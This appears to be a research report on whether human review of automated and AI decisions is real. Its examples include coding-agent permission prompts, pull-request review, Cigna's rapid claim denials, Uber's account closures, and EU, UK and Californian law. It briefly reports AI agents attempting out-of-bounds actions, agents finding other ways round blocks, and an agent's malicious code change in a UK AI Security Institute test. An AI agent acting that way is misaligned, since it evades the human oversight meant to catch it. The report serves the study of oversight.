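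In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant, who made the final decision. It referred all seven actions that went too far, but participants still approved 46 percent of them. Auto mode gives more protection in such cases because it blocks the action unless the agent finds another way or the user intervenes.

A third group could set standing rules in advance but mostly deferred the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. The comparison with the other groups is less reliable because Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, and because people saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask".

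Developers' own accounts suggest that they review approval prompts unevenly. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 48 percent said that they read them carefully, 21 percent that they approved by default, and a third that they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, which was not a reliable difference. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70 percent) than among those who did not (43 percent).

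Both surveys relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 responses after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones. People may also overstate how carefully they read. Still, the finding about careful code reviewers matters to auditors, because a good record of reviewing code is weak evidence of how the same developer answers permission prompts. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

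### Review of the finished code

Most software teams also have a later check. A developer submits changes as a pull request, a colleague reviews them, and the team merges them into the shared code. The platform records who approved the request and any comments they wrote, so this review leaves a fuller log than a permission prompt does.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per active developer was 2.09 times its level in early 2025.

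| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, but a silent approval leaves no evidence of that reading, and reviewers with twice the load had less time for it.

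The usual measures of quality barely moved. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat despite a slow decline, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality for the same reason a steady approval rate is. If reviewers catch fewer faults while the share of faulty changes stays the same, more changes go through, and the merge rate stays flat or rises slightly.

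Reverts are more informative because they happen after the review, but a team reverts only the faulty changes that someone notices. The revert rate is 2 percent if 4 percent of merged changes are faulty and the team reverts half of them, but also if 8 percent are faulty and the team reverts a quarter. When fewer people read the code, the share of changes that are faulty could rise while the share of faulty changes that anyone finds falls.

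The flat revert rate makes it unlikely that the company began merging large amounts of plainly broken code, because programs would have failed and staff would have had to undo the changes. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, apparently because these developers were busier. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

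Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. He and colleagues found that, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written code was as likely as other code to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more human comments. But people examined a smaller share of all code as the volume grew. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so the company could reach it without anyone noticing the drop in review from that number.

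Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, and a median of 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing without review, whereas *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. Differences in project selection and averaging probably explain much of the disagreement, since a few very active projects can dominate a pooled figure but not a median.

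Human review of code can still stop an attack. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious change, though one rejection is not enough to estimate how often reviewers catch such changes.

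## Health insurers' reviews of automated claim denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off on software's decisions to deny payment for patients' care. They left no comments to show that they had read the claims, but internal records gave an average time of 1.2 seconds per decision. That figure became a central allegation in lawsuits over whether the doctors had reviewed anything. Careless reviews left patients with bills. Patients can appeal, which gives insurers a second source of evidence about their reviewers' errors, but few do.

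### How PxDx worked

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Normally a nurse screens the claim, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often saved money by paying for cheap tests.

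PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", removed most of that cost. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it accepted each test or treatment, and software checked the procedure and diagnosis codes on each claim against the list. If the codes matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they did not, the software sent the claim to a medical director, who could sign denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing fifty took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

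One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician who had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds shows

According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors accounted for most of the denials, and the busiest signed 121,000. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would have taken her about ten years of full-time work.

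A few claims could have been reviewed carefully even if most were denied instantly, but the average review time limits how many. If the average is m and a proper review takes at least t, the share of claims that got one is at most m/t. With an average of 1.2 seconds and a minimum of ten minutes, that is 0.2 percent, or 600 of the 300,000 claims, and only if the doctors spent no time on the rest. If one minute is enough to review a claim for a simple blood test, the limit rises to 2 percent.

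ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second average to Cigna's documents but does not explain how it was calculated. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a later article by the same news organisations, describes a monthly spreadsheet that gave a "handle time" for every type of task. The 1.2 seconds may be the handle time for PxDx, though the reporters do not say so. Cigna told them that a handle time was the average time its doctors took to issue a decision, while former Cigna doctors said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. If the former doctors are right and the 1.2 seconds is a handle time, it was a target, and the doctors' actual average could have been different.

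In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second average inaccurate but do not offer another number. Even if the true average were ten times as long, or 12 seconds, at most 2 percent of the claims could have had a ten-minute review.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. It said the process used simple sorting technology to match codes, without algorithms, AI or machine learning, and that PxDx denials were about 1 percent of its claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims*. The review took place after treatment, so it determined who paid and did not stop anyone from getting care.

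Cigna is probably right that PxDx was not AI in the usual sense. It was a fixed rule, like the property insurer's check on claims above $15,000. It compared codes with a list, which makes it an algorithm by most definitions. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label makes little difference to whether a doctor reviewed the claim, because a doctor who signs fifty denials at a time does the same amount of checking whether a list or a language model produced them.

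The stronger part of Cigna's defence is its lawyers' statement in the scheduling report that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. A doctor can compare two codes with a policy much faster than she can read a medical record, though 1.2 seconds is hardly enough time even for that. But this defence makes it hard to see what the doctor contributed, since her signature adds nothing to the software's answer if the codes are enough to decide the claim, and she needs the patient's file if they aren't.

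Former Cigna doctors said that the numbers in the spreadsheet behind ProPublica's figures were denials, so the figures do not show how often a medical director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay. If Cigna could show a substantial number of such decisions, that would be good evidence that its doctors did more than sign denials.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors' reviews took 1.2 seconds each. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the order does not establish how long the reviews took. He accepted that a doctor who spent so little time on each request could not oversee the software.

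The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they could approve or reject each denial. Judge Drozd replied that the plan's wording did not mean that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

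Cigna's records also helped its defence. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produced a particular kind of letter, and that no such letter existed for three of the six patients. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence. The judge found that the software had not handled their claims, and they lost the parts of the case that depended on it. Patients cannot see how an insurer reviewed their claims, so they have to rely on its records even when they dispute those records.

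The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits. The remaining claims were that Cigna had failed in its duty to plan members and had broken California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 two of the original patients were still named as plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent everyone in their position. The documents may show how Cigna measured review time. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate.

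### A score for speed

Cigna also measured the speed of its doctors' ordinary reviews, in which they were supposed to consider the patient's records. In the spreadsheets from early 2022, Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for approval before treatment and four and a half to a decision about leaving hospital, and gave each doctor a score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so Rucker and Armstrong tried multiplying the number of cases by the allotted times and dividing by the hours worked. Their formula reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within two points for all but one of the others.

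Debby Day, a medical director who had worked at Cigna since 2005, had one of the lower scores. In October 2020 the company put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 percent and warned that she could lose her job. If she had handled only four-minute requests and done no other work, she would have needed to finish each in under six minutes. Finding an error took extra time but added nothing to the score.

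Doctors could easily miss some of the errors Day described if they read only the nurse's recommendation and not the patient's record. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip. Another file named the mother as the patient instead of her newborn. Nurses also supplied wording for the denials. Day and another former medical director said that colleagues called relying on the nurses' work in this way "click and close".

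Cigna told the reporters that it did not tolerate such behaviour and had never heard the term. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staff numbers, not to evaluate doctors. It later added that managers might discuss the score with a doctor whose score was far out of line. A 2019 email from Day's manager supports her account, because it lists case volume among the factors in raises and bonuses. However, none of her evidence shows how many wrong denials her faster colleagues issued.

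Cigna also argued that pressure to work fast would not favour denials, since approving everything would be quicker. That is true if the doctor starts without a drafted decision. When a nurse has already drafted a denial, accepting it is quickest, so a doctor under time pressure is likely to do that.

### UnitedHealth's forecasts of recovery time

Staff can also have little freedom to disagree with the software even when they spend plenty of time on a case. This is the concern about nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It forecasts how many days a patient leaving hospital will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, based on a comparison with earlier patients. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within a narrow margin of the forecast.

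Suppose the forecast stay for a woman with a broken hip is 17 days, and case managers have a target of keeping the actual stay within one day of the forecast. On day 16 her therapist reports that she still cannot climb the stairs to her flat. A case manager who extends her stay by a week because of the report misses the target and may have to defend the decision to a superior. Ending payment on day 17 meets the target and needs no defense, whether or not the manager read the report. Over many cases, staff therefore learn to follow the forecast. The review log could record an hour of reading and several pages of notes for each patient, and the decisions could still match the forecast nearly every time.

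Such a target also makes the forecast look accurate in the insurer's data. If payment stops on day 17, many patients will leave at about that time because they cannot afford to stay. A fairer test would have clinicians estimate the necessary stay before seeing the forecast, or track how many patients fell or returned to hospital after discharge.

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is a guide to the care a patient may need. It says decisions follow the terms of the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. This may accurately describe who has formal authority, but it does not establish whether staff could use that authority without being penalised.

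The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists a further scheduling order of 31 March 2026, so the case was still in its preliminary stages at that date. The insurance broker NFP cites a US Senate committee report that linked the spread of AI-based claims software to a surge in the largest insurers' refusals to cover care after a hospital stay. The surge could reflect wrongful denials or stricter application of the rules.

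### What a log needs besides time

Review time is therefore much more useful for showing that a review did not happen than for showing that one did. A long time may mean only that the window was open, as with Marsh's claim file, and even a doctor who read closely may not have been free to disagree if a target had already determined the outcome. Setting a minimum time would not help much, because a doctor who must keep each file open for four minutes can open several at once and wait.

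A log of which pages the doctor opened is harder to fake than a record of review time, which a doctor can lengthen by waiting. In the case of the injured hip, it could show whether she opened the medical record as well as the nurse's recommendation. For PxDx, the log should also give the number of claims in each batch, so that fifty denials with the same timestamp are not mistaken for fifty separate reviews. The log can't prove that a doctor understood a page, but if she never opened the one with the decisive fact, that is strong evidence that she did not review the claim properly.

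Reasons specific to the patient are useful partly because other people can check them. Cigna's lawyers point out that its PxDx letters gave the reason for the denial and the policy behind it, but software can fill in both from the codes. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and the letter gave the more specific reason that his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. This suggests that somebody had consulted his records. It also showed that the decision was weak, because he needed the test to document a deficiency. An auditor could search a log for identical reasons, then have another doctor compare a sample of the remaining reasons with the patients' files.

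### Why reversals on appeal mislead

A reversal on appeal is the closest this system has to a known error. Van Terheyden took his case to a reviewer outside Cigna, who found seven months after the blood test that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Insurers could link each reversal to the doctor who signed the denial, as a software team can trace a reverted change to the person who approved it. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

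Most patients never appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx denial. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and forecast 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 a denial. At the estimated rate, patients would appeal about 890 of those denials. Former employees said the company knew that many people would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal.

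Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and v the share of those appeals that succeed. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from av, if every unappealed denial was correct, to av + (1 − a), if every unappealed denial was wrong.

| Denials appealed | Appeals that succeed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
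|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A high success rate on appeal does not show that the software has an equally high error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Critics of insurers often equate the two, as does the complaint against UnitedHealth. An insurer understates its errors if it divides reversals by all denials and cites the low result as proof of careful reviews, because this counts a denial as correct whenever the patient gave up. Internal appeals can also repeat the original error, as van Terheyden's did.

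The insurer could estimate its error rate much more accurately by having independent doctors review the full files for a random sample of denials, whether appealed or not. A sample of 400 would give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true rate. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 67 hours, less than the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors apparently spent on 300,000 denials.

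### What state laws ask of the reviewer

California already required a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any denial based on medical necessity. The patients accuse Cigna of breaking this rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules on software. An AI or other program may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software that insurers use in these reviews must also consider such information and may not rely only on data about groups of patients, so a forecast based mainly on how long other people took to recover might not comply.

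Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a claim or request for approval before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source, which would include a nurse's draft as well as a program's output.

The California and Arizona laws both call for a substantive review, and on a plain reading, denying fifty unread claims in a batch would violate either one. But neither law requires the insurer to prove how the clinician carried out the review. They don't set a minimum review time or require insurers to log which pages the clinician opened or have outside doctors re-examine a sample of denials. California comes closer because it requires insurers to let regulators inspect their software, but that inspection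 reveals little about what the doctor did with the software's output. An insurer in Arizona could replace a button that denies claims in batches with one button per claim, and its records would then show a named doctor making an individual decision every second or two.

Regulators can still ask for more than the statutes prescribe. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble meeting the state's requirement that reviews be objective and flexible. According to HealthLeaders, the US Department of Labor has been investigating how insurers use and supervise doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage, and whether those doctors judge cases fairly. To assess the doctors' fairness, investigators will need the files the doctors had when they made their decisions, as well as the decisions they signed.

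## What courts and laws accept as proof of human involvement

Uber said that two specialist employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account for fraud, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded from the evidence that their involvement was little more than symbolic. No court has yet decided the similar question of whether Cigna's doctors did enough to count as reviewers. Laws in the EU, the UK and California now distinguish real human involvement from nominal involvement, though they cover different decisions and require different records.

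### The Uber drivers' case

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers because it believed they had committed fraud. It described the closures as final, with no possibility of reactivation, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber accepted that software had looked for signs of fraud but denied that it had made the decisions. Uber said that when the software raised a fraud signal, a specialised team investigated the facts using internal protocols and its own experience, and two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. As described, this is a stronger check than Marsh working alone at the insurer.

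In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention. Dutch procedure may have contributed to the result, because civil courts there generally accept statements of fact that the other side does not properly contest. But the same court ordered Uber's competitor Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) believe this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

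The Court of Appeal overturned the Uber ruling because it had too little information about the people involved and what they had done. TaxiPoint reports that staff in Krakow had made the decisions remotely, that the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, and that Uber had not made the employees' qualifications clear. *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, adds that Uber gave no examples of drivers its risk team had contacted, and no figures. The court held that the decisions about three of the four drivers had been solely automated.

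Fountain Court (2023) gives the court's key phrase in English as "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". A barrister at these chambers had advised the drivers' lawyer. Personnel Today put it slightly more harshly, reporting that the review was nothing more than a symbolic act.

A log with two names and a time for each closure would have supported Uber's description of its procedure, but it would not have resolved these doubts. Contact with the driver matters because he may have information the software lacks, such as that a blocked road forced a detour. The employees' location seems less important, since someone in Krakow can study a route map as well as someone in London, provided she can also reach the driver.

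Because Uber lost on this point, it owed the drivers an explanation of how the decisions had been made. The court rejected Uber's argument that the way its fraud detection worked was a trade secret. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports a penalty of €584,000.

### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

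The drivers relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing access to one's work counts as such an effect. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

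A decision in which a person had a real part falls outside Article 22, so companies have a strong reason to claim that someone was involved. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, quotes a warning from the EU data protection regulators' joint guidelines that a company cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines come close to requiring a substantive review. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

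The Dutch draft shows why a reviewer may need more data than the algorithm used. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, an address field is blank because the person has a protected address. A reviewer who is allowed to look only at the algorithm's inputs could miss both explanations, and the draft warns that a decision reviewed this way might still count as solely automated.

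Reviewers can also have all the facts but too little freedom to decide. The draft describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and instructs its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. A log might record a long, well-reasoned review of every claim but not that instruction. The Dutch Data Protection Authority does not assume that people decide better than software, and notes that reviewers have their own biases. It published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the authority asks in that guidance that human intervention serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

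The same Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. It found that, without any human intervention, Uber had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Records of who decided those 126 cases, and on what evidence, would help greatly to settle the disagreement about permanent removals.

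For some decisions, reviewing each case is hardly possible. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective action, the claimants argue that Article 22 also forbids Uber from setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. Nobody could examine every ride offer before a driver receives it, so adding a reviewer would not be a realistic defence. If the claimants are right that these decisions are significant, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it allocates work.

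### Scores that largely settle the decision

The EU Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay loans. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

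The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step had counted as a decision, the applicant could have lost her protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

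Suppose a bank's staff refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores and sign every refusal. The signatures show that people took part, but not how much the score influenced them. The 99 percent refusal rate does not show this either, because the score may be accurate and the staff may have reached the same answer independently. Better evidence would be notes on each applicant's income and debts, and an explanation of why the bank approved the other ten.

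The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score about a person, so it does not automatically extend to every AI output that a reviewer reads. It is unclear whether a court would treat a summary of a claim file the same way, even if claims staff almost always followed it.

The Dutch government told parliament that automated risk selection, in which software only selects cases for a check, falls outside Article 22 if the person faces consequences only after meaningful manual handling and the public body meets further conditions. An exception report can therefore be lawful even when most of its flags are false. But if an agency suspends a benefit payment as soon as the software flags it, the person faces the consequence before anyone has reviewed the case, and a careful review a month later does not make that suspension a human decision.

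### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the GDPR, companies may cite human involvement to avoid a restriction. The EU's AI Act instead makes human oversight a duty, but only for two groups of systems it classes as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, grading students, and pricing life and health insurance. The second is AI that is, or is part of, a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. After a postponement in 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products.

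Software that closes drivers' accounts would be high-risk because the list covers decisions to end working relationships. The property insurer's claim summaries probably would not be, since the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A system for a listed use can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

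Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the article does not list the fields a log must contain, and it does not require a record of what a reviewer read or why she agreed.

It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock, is excluded. For each use of a remote identification system, the log must contain at least:

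- the start and end date and time;
- the reference database;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not bind some of the most likely users.

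Suppose each verifier would reject 60 of 100 wrong matches. If the two work independently, both will accept about 16 of the 100. If the second copies the first one's answer, both will accept 40. The log required by Article 12 would contain the same two names either way. To show that the two verified the matches separately, an organisation would also have to record when each person decided and whether either could see the other's answer.

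Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires all high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system operates, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

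Six months is short compared with the time such disputes take. According to Reuters, the Dutch fine of August 2026 concerned events from 2018 to 2022. An organisation that deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed might comply with the Act but have no evidence to give a court.

Tools that check compliance may also give a misleading picture of what the Act requires. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. Its mandatory log fields include the system's and operator's identities, the input, the output and risk flags. These are sensible, but Article 12 does not prescribe that list for high-risk systems in general. The tool matched two experts' judgments fairly well on 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, but it checks only what companies write about their oversight and does not observe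 anyone reviewing a decision.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

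The larger change is to the consequences of failing the test. British companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A company that would once have hired someone to sign off decisions can now often admit that they are automated and offer a proper review to those who ask. That may well protect people better than having someone spend a few seconds reviewing every decision.

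The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more practical detail in *Human review*, part of its toolkit for audits. The page calls for reviewers with appropriate qualifications, a manageable caseload, and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. These expectations are not part of the statutory test, and the page still cites the old Article 22.

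The toolkit gives organisations two instructions about logs. The first is to record when a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. If they did only this, a reviewer who never disagreed would leave an empty log, and nobody could tell whether she had examined hundreds of correct decisions or none. The second is to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, which is much more useful because it also covers cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

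California's privacy regulations contain the most exact definition. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which includes using its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

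The rules cover significant decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. If no reviewer meets all three conditions, the business must give people notice, information on request and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. These duties do not apply if a reviewer meets the conditions, so a Californian business has the same incentive as a European one to describe its staff as decision-makers. The definition does not specify a record that would prove this description true.

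| Law | Decisions or systems covered | Who must show what | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation: a competent person with authority considered the relevant data | Reasons for each case; reviewers' training and powers |
| SCHUFA ruling | Automated scores on which someone else's decision strongly depends | Score provider and user: the score did not largely settle the decision | Other evidence considered; reasons for departing from the score |
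| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems | Provider: the system can record relevant events | Automatic event log |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Remote biometric identification, with exceptions to the two-person check | Provider and deployer: two competent people separately confirmed the match | Both names, with the time and finding of each |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems | Provider: people can oversee and override the system; deployer: it assigned suitable people | Tests of the override function; training and staffing records |
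| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions about people | The organisation: human involvement was meaningful, or the safeguards were in place | Reasons for each case; extent of profiling |
| California's rules | Listed significant decisions | The business: the reviewer met all three conditions | Training, evidence examined, and power to change the decision |

### One account closure under each law

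Suppose a ride-hailing company's log contains this entry for a driver: "Account 5521, fraud confirmed, close. Reviewers 14 and 22 agree. 12 May 2026, 14:32." The software had flagged the driver for fourteen detours in a week.

The entry shows that two people responded and agreed. It does not record whether they looked at the routes, what training they had, or whether anyone asked the driver for an explanation. The Amsterdam District Court accepted a description of much the same procedure in 2021, but the Court of Appeal's reasons suggest that it would not be enough now.

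Once the AI Act's duties apply, the entry could be part of an adequate log under Article 12. It would not show that the system's design allowed effective oversight, as Article 14 requires, or that reviewers 14 and 22 were competent and had real authority, as Article 26 requires. In the UK, the company would also need to show how far it had relied on profiling, but the entry omits the fraud score. In California, the entry would not adequately support any of the three conditions. The account closed after the reviewers agreed, but the software might have closed it even if they had disagreed.

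A better entry would link to the fourteen routes and the driver's reply, and record when the account actually closed. Reviewer 14 might have written: "The driver says there were roadworks on Mill Street. The closure notice confirms this for nine trips. The other five pass nowhere near it, and passengers on three complained." Reviewer 22 would record a finding before seeing Reviewer 14's. The company would keep both reviewers' training records and a few examples of accounts that reviewers had kept open against the software's recommendation. Together these records would probably satisfy all the tests of human involvement, although a court could still decide that five unexplained detours don't prove fraud.

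### Logs that comply but cannot support a finding

Janssen argues that a log can satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to support a finding about oversight under Article 14. To answer a legal question about an event, he writes, a record must classify the event in the law's terms and contain the relation on which the answer depends. To establish whether a human could have intervened, the record must identify someone with the authority to stop the action and show that this person had usable time before it took effect, and the entry for account 5521 does neither.

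Janssen predicts that adding more log data without these two features will do less and less to answer the remaining questions. A million timestamps would not show whether reviewer 14 was allowed to keep an account open. He also concedes that a record with both features may be false or incomplete. In his register of claims, he grades the argument about Articles 12 and 14 as defensible but contestable.

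The argument is convincing about what the log alone can show, but courts can usually also hear the reviewers, read their instructions and examine their employment records. Uber could in principle have shown how qualified its staff were without changing any log entries. A log with little detail is therefore a serious weakness only if the company has no other good evidence, which will often be the case because memories fade and staff leave.

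His criterion also covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events. Whether a company's oversight is effective in general depends on how many errors its reviewers catch, which even a perfect record of one case cannot show.

### The cost of richer logs, and surveillance of reviewers

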